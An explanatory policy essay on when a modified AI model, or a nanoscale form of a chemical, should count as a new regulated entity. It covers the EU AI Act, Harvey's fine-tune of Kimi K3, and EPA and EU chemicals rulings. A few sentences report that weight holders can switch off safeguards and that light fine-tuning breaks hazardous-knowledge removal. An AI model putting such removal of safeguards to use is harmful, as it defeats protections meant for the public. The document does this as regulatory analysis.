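# When should a modified AI model count as a new regulated entity?

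## Why it matters whether a changed product counts as new

Some products may be sold only after a safety assessment. Because these products can change, the rules must also specify when a changed product needs reassessment, meaning a new legal or safety review of something already assessed in an earlier form. The condition that makes reassessment compulsory is called the trigger. Chemicals regulators have argued over triggers since the 2000s, when manufacturers began selling familiar substances as very small particles. AI regulators now have a similar problem because companies routinely make new models by altering existing ones.

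Titanium dioxide is a white powder that manufacturers put in paint, paper, plastics, cosmetics and food. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a workplace exposure limit eight times stricter for ultrafine titanium dioxide, whose particles are less than 100 nanometres across, than for the ordinary fine powder, although both have the same chemical formula. Its *Occupational Exposure to Titanium Dioxide* (2011) recommends at most 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air for the ultrafine powder and 2.4 for the fine powder.

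On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download, alter and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). According to Moonshot AI, the legal-software company Harvey introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 with extra training in legal work, on 20 August. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks and about 150 processors running for two months, so the work presumably began before Kimi K3's public release. Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports that the share of test tasks on which the model met every grading criterion rose from 10.8% to 19.7%. Whether Tenet counts as a new model or as Kimi K3 with extra training affects who must document it and who is responsible for its faults.

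### What follows when a product counts as new

A new product needs its own data, which somebody has to pay for and wait for. In the United States, a company must submit a new nanoscale chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for review before it can enter the market, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or company it holds responsible for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), providers have had to produce technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission can fine providers that do not comply.

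Counting either too many or too few modified models as new does harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinationals, change other companies' models, and that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. A full assessment could easily cost more than the change it covers. But a modifier can also remove safeguards that the original developer installed to meet its own legal duties, and if nothing triggers reassessment, the rules on the original developer achieve little.

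Arguments on this subject often confuse three legal outcomes: a new entity, more information about the same entity, and a new responsible party.

If a regulator treats a changed product as a new entity, the earlier assessment no longer covers it. Under recital 128 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system "should be considered to be a new AI system" if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. It should then undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the legal requirements.

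A regulator demands much less when it treats a changed product as the same entity and only asks for more information about it. In January 2017 EPA required companies that make or process existing chemicals at the nanoscale to report once on information such as production volume, use, exposure and any available health data. The substance stays on the market while EPA decides whether to take further action, and EPA states that the rule does not imply a finding of harm.

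Whether a changed product counts as new is a separate question from who is responsible for it. Under the AI Act, a third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose) becomes its provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the first provider must then, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. These high-risk duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. If the original provider makes the same change itself, it remains responsible for the system, which must still be assessed as new.

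A company that modifies a model can also take on only part of the responsibility for it. Recital 109 of the Act limits the duties of someone who modifies a general-purpose model to the modification, which may mean only adding to the existing documentation. Tenet probably doesn't trigger even these limited duties. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* cites the Commission's indicative threshold of roughly a third of the original training compute and says Harvey's work almost certainly falls well below it. Most of the obligations would then stay with Moonshot, and a European law firm using Tenet would depend on documentation that originates with Moonshot in Beijing.

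Courts may assign blame without deciding whether a changed product is new. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over obscene output. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because components they had added elicited the output.

### How developers change a model

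A current AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a common type of model, a rough estimate is six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

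Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of an existing model's weights, usually with far less data than the original training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it. The original developer need not know who will fine-tune the model or why.

Low-rank adaptation, the method that Harvey used, is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power. The developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W. Harvey set the rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, to 64. At that rank, adapting an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix means training about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million.

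In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and does not need the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Quantisation stores each weight with less numerical precision so the model takes up less memory. Storing 2.8 trillion weights takes 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The rounding usually reduces performance somewhat.

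Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory and loops that let it work through many steps. It can alter what the model can do without changing the model's weights. The model and the software together make up an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

The distinction between a model and a system matters legally because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, but it is poorly defined. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents but found no clear, consistent definitions of either term. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds the other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

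Even with good definitions, changes to a model's weights and changes to the software around it can be hard to separate in a finished product. On a test of corporate-law work, Tenet scored 74.0%, compared with a published score of 58.8% for Kimi K3. But Harvey also found that unmodified Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when it ran inside Harvey's own software. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the software rather than the new weights.

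### Why particle size changes a substance's behaviour

Smaller particles have more surface for the same mass. A sphere of diameter d and density ρ has a surface area per unit of mass of 6/(ρd), so a tenfold cut in diameter gives ten times the surface. One gram of titanium dioxide, which has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre, has a surface of about 5.7 square metres as 250-nanometre spheres and about 57 square metres as 25-nanometre spheres. In the smaller spheres, a larger share of the atoms is at the surface, where they can react with whatever the particle touches. The white pigment also becomes transparent when the average particle is smaller than about 60 nanometres.

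The toxicology fits this account fairly well. In one two-year study, rats that breathed ultrafine titanium dioxide at an average of 10 milligrams per cubic metre developed significantly more lung cancer. In another, fine powder produced lung tumours at 250 milligrams but not at 10 or 50. The two powders look like different hazards when the dose is measured by mass. When NIOSH instead measured the dose by the total surface area of the particles in the lungs, all the rat tumour data fell on a single curve. Crystal structure, which also varies between the powders, made no difference once the dose was measured by surface area.

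The evidence in humans is weaker. NIOSH found the studies of workers generally inconclusive for the fine powder, and it doubted that a dose as high as 250 milligrams is very relevant to workplaces. It classified only the ultrafine form as a potential occupational carcinogen.

EU law defines a nanoform as a form of a substance in which at least half the particles, by number, have a dimension of 1 to 100 nanometres. The 100-nanometre limit is a convention, because surface area increases steadily as particles shrink and nothing changes abruptly at that size. The definition uses particle size as an easily measured proxy for risk.

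### Three bases for deciding sameness

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered AI model becomes a distinct one. They mention the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. A regulator still has to decide, and can broadly go by what the product is made of, how much somebody modified it, and how it behaves.

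Chemistry has traditionally used composition to decide whether two substances are the same. Composition is stable and easy to check, but it does not distinguish fine from ultrafine titanium dioxide, so it cannot account for the eightfold difference between their exposure limits. The EU met this difficulty when it classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer by inhalation. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022 on two grounds. According to Mondaq's summary, the Commission had misjudged the reliability of a key study, and the law allows such a classification only for a substance with an intrinsic property to cause cancer. The higher court upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). According to pinfa, a flame-retardant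 trade association, it did not examine the second ground, so that court has not settled whether a hazard that comes from particle size can count as intrinsic.

A test of composition has the opposite problem when applied to AI models. A model is made of its weights, and quantisation or even the slightest fine-tuning changes them. A strict test would therefore treat nearly every variant as a new model, including many that nobody could tell apart in use.

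The amount of work done on a product is easier to measure than its effect. A developer knows how much compute and data went into a fine-tune and can report both before release. But a small amount of work can have a large effect. In Tenet's case, a modest amount of training nearly doubled the number of legal tasks completed. Measuring work also encourages companies to look for ways around the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a company that steers a model with carefully chosen prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it can argue it has made no substantial modification, even though the effect on behaviour may be the same.

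Behaviour is the criterion closest to the purpose of a safety assessment. It also settles some easy cases, since moving a model to different chips or storing it in another file format changes its implementation but not its outputs. But behaviour is expensive to measure, and the result depends on which tests are used. Tenet, for example, improved a great deal on long legal assignments, by only two percentage points on a set of contract tasks, and hardly at all on tests of legal knowledge. Tests of capabilities (what a model is able to do) would also miss a change in its propensities (what it tends to do), which Pacchiardi and colleagues note may change the risk even when capabilities stay the same.

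Composition and effort are probably best seen as cheap predictors of behaviour, and worth using to the extent that they predict it.

### Where the comparison with chemicals is weakest

Particles are only an analogy for AI models. Chemicals law sets no precedent for AI, and a rule that works for powders may be useless for software.

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, whereas every further tonne of titanium dioxide needs ore, energy and a factory. Regulators can therefore use quantity as a filter for chemicals. EPA's regular chemical reporting, for example, covers certain chemicals only above 25,000 pounds. The number of copies of a model does not track its developer's effort or resources in the same way, because one upload can supply everybody.

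Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. Buyers of titanium dioxide may also treat it, and NIOSH found that some coatings make it more toxic, but each batch requires materials and equipment. One person can change an open-weight model once and share the result with everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that holders of the weights can trivially switch off outside safeguards, such as filters on prompts and responses, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

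The science is also less advanced for AI models than for titanium dioxide. NIOSH could use surface area to put the results for both titanium dioxide powders on one curve. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

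## Carbon nanotubes and other nanoscale chemicals in US law

Under US chemicals law, whether a product is new depends on its composition. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, but not pesticides, foods, drugs or cosmetics, which fall under other laws. The Act requires EPA to keep an inventory of chemical substances in US commerce. Substances on the inventory count as existing, and all others count as new.

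A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new substance. EPA reviews the notice and may restrict the substance or require tests. When manufacture begins, the company notifies EPA again, and EPA adds the substance to the inventory. Other companies can then make the same substance without a notice of their own, unless EPA has set special conditions. Whether a company must file a notice therefore depends largely on what counts as "the same substance."

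### Molecular identity

The Act defines a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity" but does not define molecular identity. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (January 2008) bases it on four features: the types and number of atoms in a molecule, the types and number of bonds, which atoms connect to which, and how the atoms are arranged in space. Substances that differ in any of these have different identities. For example, ethane and propane have different numbers of atoms, while butane and isobutane have the same atoms connected differently. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but each atom in graphite bonds to three others in a flat sheet, while each atom in diamond bonds to four others in a three-dimensional lattice.

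EPA counts anatase and brookite, two of the crystal forms of titanium dioxide, as different substances because their atoms form different lattices, tetragonal in anatase and orthorhombic in brookite. Making anatase particles ten times smaller does not change the lattice. EPA regards a particle as an aggregate of molecules with no chemical bonds between them, and holds that changing the size of the aggregate does not change the molecules. EPA therefore counts coarse and nanoscale anatase as one substance.

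This explanation suits sugar better than titanium dioxide. A sugar crystal is a stack of separate molecules, whereas a titanium dioxide particle is held together by chemical bonds throughout. Atoms at the surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside, so a smaller particle has, on average, slightly different bonding. EPA could still reasonably say that the lattice is the same, but its conclusion follows less directly from the chemistry than the paper suggests.

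EPA's test also fits the toxicology badly. It separates titanium dioxide powders by crystal structure and ignores particle size, but NIOSH's analysis linked lung tumours in rats to the particles' surface area rather than their crystal structure.

An inventory listing covers a substance at every particle size. If a company submits a notice for a coarse powder and EPA lists it, anyone may later sell a 20-nanometre version as an existing chemical, even if no one ever told EPA that the substance existed at the nanoscale. Likewise, if EPA reviews and lists the nanoscale form first, anyone may later sell the coarse form.

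J. Clarence Davies, who had helped to draft the Act, and the physicist Andrew Maynard objected to this approach. Both worked at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington. They argued that companies make nanomaterials because small size changes how a substance behaves, so a test that ignores size treats the products most likely to have new effects as existing substances.

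EPA did not dispute that size can change a substance's properties. It argued that Congress had defined a chemical substance by molecular identity, so two forms with the same molecular identity are the same substance even if they behave differently. EPA added that a chemical's form may still matter when it evaluates risk and decides whether to act under other parts of the Act. The statutory argument has some force, because an agency cannot replace the words of a statute with a better test. But the four features were EPA's own reading of an undefined phrase. EPA described them as non-binding principles that reflected its past practice, so it probably had more freedom to interpret the phrase than it used.

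### Carbon nanotubes as new chemicals

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube a few nanometres across. Multi-walled nanotubes consist of several such tubes, one inside another. Each atom in a nanotube bonds to three others in a hexagonal pattern, as in a single layer of graphite. Since graphite was already on the inventory, a manufacturer could plausibly argue that its nanotubes were too.

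EPA once seemed to agree. It told a chemical manufacturer that a material was already on the inventory, but later decided that the material was a carbon nanotube and required a premanufacture notice. Other companies had apparently taken the earlier reply to cover nanotubes in general. EPA corrected them in *Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes* (2008), published on 31 October, explaining that it now generally considered nanotubes distinct from graphite and the other forms of carbon on the inventory, so many might be new chemicals. It expected to start focusing compliance checks on nanotubes sometime after 1 March 2009.

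Industry complained that EPA had stated no criterion. The October notice does not identify the feature that separates a nanotube from graphite, or how much two nanotubes must differ before they count as two substances. The January paper suggests that the relevant feature is the arrangement of atoms in space, which changes when a flat sheet becomes a tube. But nanotubes also vary in diameter, number of walls and the angle at which the sheet is rolled, and each of these differences changes the arrangement too. If EPA applied its features strictly, almost every grade of nanotube could count as a new chemical. A company in doubt can submit a formal inquiry, and EPA will check its product against the inventory.

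EPA's practice since then suggests that it draws fairly fine distinctions. Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* summarises an OECD report that lists six premanufacture notices for nanoscale materials under review in 2025. Four were for multi-walled carbon nanotubes, which would be hard to explain if one listing covered the whole class.

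A nanotube can face a full review that nanoscale anatase avoids, because anatase had a listed ordinary form with the same lattice and nanotubes did not. EPA reached this result without comparing the hazards of the two materials.

### Significant new use rules

EPA often lets a company make a new nanoscale material only under a consent order, which sets conditions for that company. To hold other companies to similar conditions, EPA issues a significant new use rule. The rule designates certain uses of a substance as new, and a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting one of them. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes conditions on uses, protective equipment and environmental releases, as well as requirements for toxicity tests.

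In September 2010, EPA issued significant new use rules for two carbon nanotubes, one single-walled and one multi-walled. Handling them without specified protective clothing and respirators counted as a new use. According to Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*, a later rule for another multi-walled nanotube took effect on 22 September 2026. It treats as a new use any use other than as an additive in battery manufacture, and any processing without engineering controls that are at least 94% efficient. A company that wants to do either must notify EPA and wait for its decision.

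Here a change in use or handling triggers review, even if the product stays the same. A manufacturer that put an identical nanotube into a tyre instead of a battery could need a new review. The Act also allows significant new use rules for existing chemicals, so EPA can use them to review a nanoscale form without calling it a new substance. But EPA has to justify each rule, and it chose a weaker tool for nanoscale forms of existing chemicals as a group.

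### The 2017 reporting rule

EPA first asked companies to volunteer information on nanoscale substances. Between January 2008 and December 2009, 31 companies or associations did so for 132 substances, according to EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015). EPA estimated that these were only about 10% of the nanoscale substances that might be on the market. In 2015 it proposed to make reporting compulsory, and EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) set out the final rule.

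The rule applies to solids with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres if a company makes them that small to obtain a "unique and novel" property. It exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million but has no minimum production volume. EPA had found that at least 170 of the about 200 nanoscale substances it had reviewed had volumes below 22,000 pounds, so the volume thresholds in its ordinary reporting rules would have excluded most of them.

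A substance is also exempt if particles in the nanoscale range make up less than 1% of its weight. In a mixture of 50-nanometre and 500-nanometre spheres, each large sphere weighs as much as 1,000 small ones, so if the small spheres make up 1% of the weight, they are about 91% of the particles. A powder just below that limit would be exempt from the US rule but would easily pass the EU's test for a nanoform, which is based on the number of particles. EPA acknowledged that very large particles can distort a measurement by weight, but chose weight because it is the measure companies use most widely.

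In guidance published that August, EPA (2017) explained that properties which change steadily with particle size, such as surface area, do not meet the "unique and novel" condition. Titanium dioxide meets it if it becomes transparent below 100 nanometres, but not if it remains an opaque white pigment at that size. Transparency can therefore make a powder reportable but surface area alone cannot, even though surface area was the measure that best accounted for lung tumours in rats.

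EPA's defence is that when a substance's useful properties change, other properties usually change too. Gold that turns red at the nanoscale has probably also changed in surface area and in other ways that affect living tissue, so its colour can serve as a proxy for hazard. Industry groups called this theory unsupported. It is reasonable for gold, but it doesn't justify leaving out the white titanium dioxide powder, whose surface area has grown in the same way.

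### When a nanoscale form counts as discrete

A company that makes several nanoscale forms of one substance must report each "discrete form" separately. A form can count as discrete because of its shape, its coating or a combination of measured changes.

A new shape qualifies if the company engineered it. EPA gives the example of gold rods, which have different optical properties from gold spheres. Natural variation in shape does not count. A coating of a different substance also qualifies, even if no one has measured how much the particle's behaviour has changed.

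When the shape and coating stay the same, a new form must be reported only if it meets all three of these conditions. The company must have changed its process in order to alter the particles' size or properties. The mean particle size must have shifted by more than seven standard deviations. At least one of four other properties must also have changed by more than seven of its own standard deviations: zeta potential (the electric potential near the particle's surface), specific surface area, surface reactivity, or dispersion stability (how well a suspension of the particles keeps its properties over time). EPA chose these four because they bear on health and safety. It combined the conditions so that accidental differences between batches, or a switch to a cheaper ingredient, would not require new reports.

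A company must report a discrete form at least 135 days before making it, or within 30 days of deciding to make it if it decides less than 135 days ahead. It may start production as soon as it has reported. EPA does not have to review the report or reach a decision, and any restriction would require a separate action. The rule differs in these ways from the 90-day premanufacture notice for new chemicals, although the two sound similar and several commenters called the rule new-chemical review under another name. The report does not require new health studies. Substances missing from the inventory are exempt from the rule because they require a premanufacture notice instead.

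Some commenters argued that EPA's 2008 position left it no authority to demand reports on each particle size, because the Act regulates substances and EPA had treated two sizes as one substance. EPA replied that the Act lets it require whatever reports it "may reasonably require" about a substance, including reports about the substance's different forms. This is consistent with the 2008 position, under which EPA cannot make a company submit a nanoscale form of an existing chemical for review as a new one but may still ask about that form.

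### The seven-standard-deviation test

The mean particle size must shift by more than 14 nanometres if the standard deviation is 2 nanometres, and by more than 56 nanometres if it is 8.

Suppose two companies sell powders of the same substance with a mean particle size of 40 nanometres. The standard deviation is 2 nanometres for one powder and 8 for the other. Both companies then reduce the mean to 20 nanometres, which roughly doubles the surface area per gram. The change is ten standard deviations for the more uniform powder, which meets the size condition, but only two and a half for the other, which does not.

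The company with the uneven powder could never pass by making its particles smaller, because a reduction of 56 nanometres from a mean of 40 would give a negative size. The same is true of any powder whose standard deviation is more than a seventh of its mean. Such a powder can pass only by becoming coarser, which is usually less worrying than becoming finer.

These figures are based on the assumption that the standard deviation describes the spread of individual particles, but EPA's texts are inconsistent on this. The binding text, reproduced in eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, refers to the "standard deviation of the mean particle size". EPA's introduction to the final rule refers to the standard deviation "of the measured values". The August 2017 guidance answers more than 50 questions but does not explain how to calculate the deviation, or how many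 particles or batches to measure.

At least three readings are possible, and they give very different thresholds. The table applies them to an invented powder whose particle sizes have a standard deviation of 8 nanometres. The standard error, which measures uncertainty in the mean, is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of particles measured.

| What the deviation describes | Value in the example | Shift needed |
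|---|---|---|
| Individual particles in one sample | 8 nm | More than 56 nm |
| Average sizes of different batches | 1.5 nm | More than 10.5 nm |
| Standard error of the mean, from 400 particles | 0.4 nm | More than 2.8 nm |

The batch reading fits EPA's purpose best, since EPA wanted to ignore accidental differences between batches. It also fits EPA's surface area example, in which a form measures 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5, and a change to 85 makes it discrete. Laboratories normally measure surface area for a whole sample, so a standard deviation has to come from repeated measurements or several batches. (The example is slightly off, because a change to 85 is exactly seven standard deviations and the rule requires more than seven.) The reading based on standard error is closest to the binding text, but a laboratory could lower that threshold as far as it liked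 by measuring more particles.

The test is laxer for less uniform products if the deviation describes individual particles, and for companies with less consistent production if it describes batches. Some allowance for inconsistent batches makes sense, since a fixed limit could require a report every time a variable process drifted. An allowance for uneven particles is harder to defend, because a laboratory can measure the mean of an uneven powder quite precisely by counting enough particles, and a change in surface area is as real in an uneven powder as in a uniform one.

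EPA's 2015 proposal avoided the problem for particle size by setting the threshold at a 10% change in the mean, which would have been 4 nanometres for both of the 40-nanometre powders. The proposal already used seven standard deviations for the other properties, and the final rule extended that test to size. Few companies would make a product uneven just to avoid a report, because customers often pay for uniformity, but a company can choose the most generous reading of "standard deviation" at no cost.

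The rule is also unclear about which starting material to use for the seven-standard-deviation test. Six trade groups listed this among their open questions when they asked EPA to delay the rule in August 2017, in *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (DiLoreto, Hilbert, West and colleagues, 2017). An attached letter from the Nanotechnology Coalition describes a company that sells carbon nanotubes in lengths of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 nanometres. The Coalition was concerned about the cost of testing every length, but the example also suggests a way around the rule. If the standard deviation is 2 nanometres, the threshold is 14 nanometres, and no 10-nanometre step exceeds it. The company could therefore go from 50 to 90 nanometres without ever meeting the size condition if it compared each product with the previous one, whereas the 70-nanometre version would already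 meet it if compared with the original.

A company may not need to do these calculations, because EPA states that it cannot require testing under this part of the Act. A company has no duty to report if the information it has, or could reasonably obtain, does not show that it makes a discrete form. A manufacturer that has measured the spread of its particles is therefore more likely to have to report than one that has not.

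### What the rule has yielded

The rule remains in force. In August 2026 its text was the same as the version EPA published in January 2017. In late 2025, EPA moved to combine the paperwork approvals for this rule and a one-time rule on asbestos.

EPA has received few reports. It had expected 2,681 companies to respond and estimated the cost to industry at about $28 million in the first year. By May 2025 it had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the preceding year, according to the OECD report that Nanotechnology Now summarises. Most of the notifications were for metals or metal oxides. Since January 2005, EPA has also received almost 300 premanufacture notices for nanoscale materials that counted as new chemicals.

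Some decline in reporting was inevitable once companies had reported the products they already made. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) lowers the expected number of responses from 1,043 a year to 285, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA attributed the drop to the end of that initial reporting. One notification in a year is still far below the 285 that EPA expected.

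The compulsory rule has produced fewer notifications than the 132 substances that companies reported to the voluntary programme. EPA points to the exemptions for substances already reported as new chemicals and for those without unique or novel properties. Companies also did not have to repeat information they had given to the voluntary programme, which helps explain the difference. The seven-standard-deviation test, the lack of any duty to measure and non-compliance may also have kept the number down. The total alone is not enough to separate these causes, because a company that decides it has no discrete form to report does not have to tell EPA.

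## Titanium dioxide and silica before the EU chemicals appeal board

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, requires companies to assess their own chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also submit a chemical safety report. The data requirements grow with the tonnage. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it together.

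REACH defines a substance as a chemical element and its compounds, along with any stabilising additives and manufacturing impurities. The definition does not mention particle size, and the 2006 text had no provisions specific to nanomaterials. In *Nanomaterials in REACH* (2008), the European Commission took the view that REACH still covered them, because it applies to substances "in whatever size, shape or physical state". A registration therefore had to include all relevant information on any nanoform as well as on the coarse, or bulk, form. A company that had registered a coarse powder and later began making it at the nanoscale had to update its registration. The nanoform might also need its own hazard classification, as nickel powder was already classified differently from solid nickel.

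On paper this was stricter than US law, under which anyone could sell a nanoscale version of a listed chemical without telling EPA. But the Commission did not settle whether a nanomaterial could ever be a separate substance. Under the laws that preceded REACH, officials had already concluded that different properties alone could not make a substance new, which is close to EPA's position. The Commission thought some nanomaterials might need identifiers beyond their composition, and it was preparing guidance. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to decide for themselves, subject to later checks.

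The tonnage threshold also applies to all forms of a substance combined. A company that makes 900 kilograms of a nanoscale powder a year does not have to register it, but would have to if it also made 200 kilograms of the coarse powder. Some groups in the Commission's discussions feared that many nanomaterials would escape registration because each company made less than a tonne. The chemical industry expected to register most of its nanomaterials because it made them in high volumes.

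### ECHA's powers to ask for more

After a company registers a substance, ECHA can run a compliance check. It compares the registration with the information that REACH requires and demands whatever is missing. ECHA does not need to suspect a risk to do this, but it cannot add to the requirements. It can ask for more through a substance evaluation, in which a national authority examines a substance that may be dangerous. ECHA can then demand almost any relevant information, but it has to show grounds for concern.

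Companies can appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal, which has a chairman, a legal member and a technical member. The Board is part of ECHA but decides independently, and companies can challenge its rulings in the EU's General Court. By June 2017 the Board had ruled on five appeals against compliance checks of nanomaterials. The companies won all five, according to the *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2017).

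### Sodium aluminium silicate

Four of those appeals concerned sodium aluminium silicate. ECHA had asked Evonik Degussa, Rhodia Opérations, J.M. Huber Finland and Iqesil for the substance's name and composition and the methods they used to analyse it. ECHA wanted separate details for each "grade" and "form", including "nanoforms", though REACH defined none of these words.

The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) in Rhodia's case quotes ECHA's attempts to define grades and forms. In one passage, ECHA described grades as "compositions of specific form", such as powders and ultra-fine powders. In another, it described a grade as a composition with a specific stoichiometry (the proportions of its elements), phase and form. It listed forms as fibres, powders, nanopowders, surface-treated forms, "etc. as relevant". ECHA thus defined a grade partly by its form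 and then asked Rhodia to report the forms of each grade. It also warned that the registration might not cover any grade that Rhodia failed to describe, so Rhodia could have lost coverage for a grade by misreading the term.

ECHA replied that composition alone cannot identify a material whose distinguishing feature is its size. It had used "grade" because neither REACH nor the official guidance had a term for the extra information. It had also assured companies by telephone that it did not want a separate entry for every commercial product. It added that "nanoform" was a common word that the companies' consortium used on its website.

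The Board annulled all four decisions on 12 October 2016 because they breached the principle of legal certainty, which requires an authority to make people's obligations clear. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Summary of Decision of 12 October 2016 of the Board of Appeal* (2016), which covers Evonik's case, explains that even a diligent company could not have been sure what to provide. The word "nanoform" added to the uncertainty because Evonik had registered the substance only as a nanomaterial, so it could not tell what ECHA wanted beyond the data it had already supplied.

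This was partly a drafting failure, and the Board sent Evonik's case back to ECHA. But Steptoe, the law firm that represented all four companies, noted more broadly that the Board had acknowledged that ECHA's guidance did not require different identity information for nanomaterials than for bulk substances. Better definitions would not have helped ECHA if REACH gave it no power to ask for the information, and whether it did was the central question in the titanium dioxide case.

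### Titanium dioxide

In June 2014 ECHA told Tioxide Europe, the lead company in the joint registration of titanium dioxide, to supply more information about the substance's identity. The request covered crystal phases, nanoforms and their surface treatment. Nine companies appealed. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal*, they argued that each company could submit such details only for itself, so ECHA should not have asked the lead company for all of them. They also argued that ECHA wanted much more detail than REACH requires. REACH lists the required information in section 2 of Annex VI, including a substance's name, formula, composition and methods of analysis.

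On 2 March 2017, the ECHA Board of Appeal annulled ECHA's request for detailed identity information on nanoforms of titanium dioxide. According to the Board's annual report, the companies had defined titanium dioxide broadly, to include the bulk forms and all possible nanoforms, so they had to provide data on health and environmental effects that covered that whole range. However, section 2 of Annex VI did not provide for such detailed identity information, so ECHA had exceeded its powers by demanding it. The Board held that legislators would have to amend the list in that annex if they thought the information necessary.

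This is a reasonable reading of the text, but under it the companies had to provide safety data on every nanoform in their registration without having to tell ECHA what those nanoforms were. ECHA could hardly judge whether the data covered a coated 20-nanometre powder if it did not know that anyone made one.

ECHA had not yet asked for the safety data. Its *Board of Appeal decision in an appeal concerning the registration requirements for nanoforms published* (2017) notes that the check covered only the identity of the substance, not the information on health and environmental effects. A demand for missing toxicity data would probably have been easier to defend legally, although ECHA would have had to work out what was missing without a list of the forms.

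### The demands on silica

For silica, ECHA used a substance evaluation, so it could ask for information that REACH does not routinely require. Manufacturers use synthetic amorphous silica, which is non-crystalline silicon dioxide, to thicken or reinforce products and to keep powders flowing, including in food, cosmetics and medicines. It comes in four types: pyrogenic (made in a flame), precipitated, gel and colloidal. Both sides agreed that every form in the companies' registrations was a nanomaterial.

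The Netherlands had proposed the evaluation because of uncertainty about nanomaterials, and ECHA issued its demands in March 2015. *ECHA Announces Two Decisions on Appeals Related to Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2017) reports that companies brought two appeals against these demands, and that ECHA acknowledged the Board had largely upheld both. The table gives the outcome of the appeal by Evonik and others, decided on 30 June 2017 (ECHA Board of Appeal, *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency*).

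| What ECHA asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Seven physical and chemical properties of each untreated form | Annulled |
| A 90-day inhalation study in rats on four forms of pyrogenic silica | Upheld |
| The uses of each untreated form | Annulled |
| Eight physical and chemical properties of each surface-treated form | Annulled |
| All available toxicity data on surface-treated forms, and a justification for any reliance on data from untreated silica | Annulled |

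The seven properties were particle size, surface area, the number of hydroxyl groups (pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms on the surface), solubility in water, density, dustiness, and the acidity at which the surface carries no net charge. For treated silica, ECHA also asked what the company had used to treat the surface.

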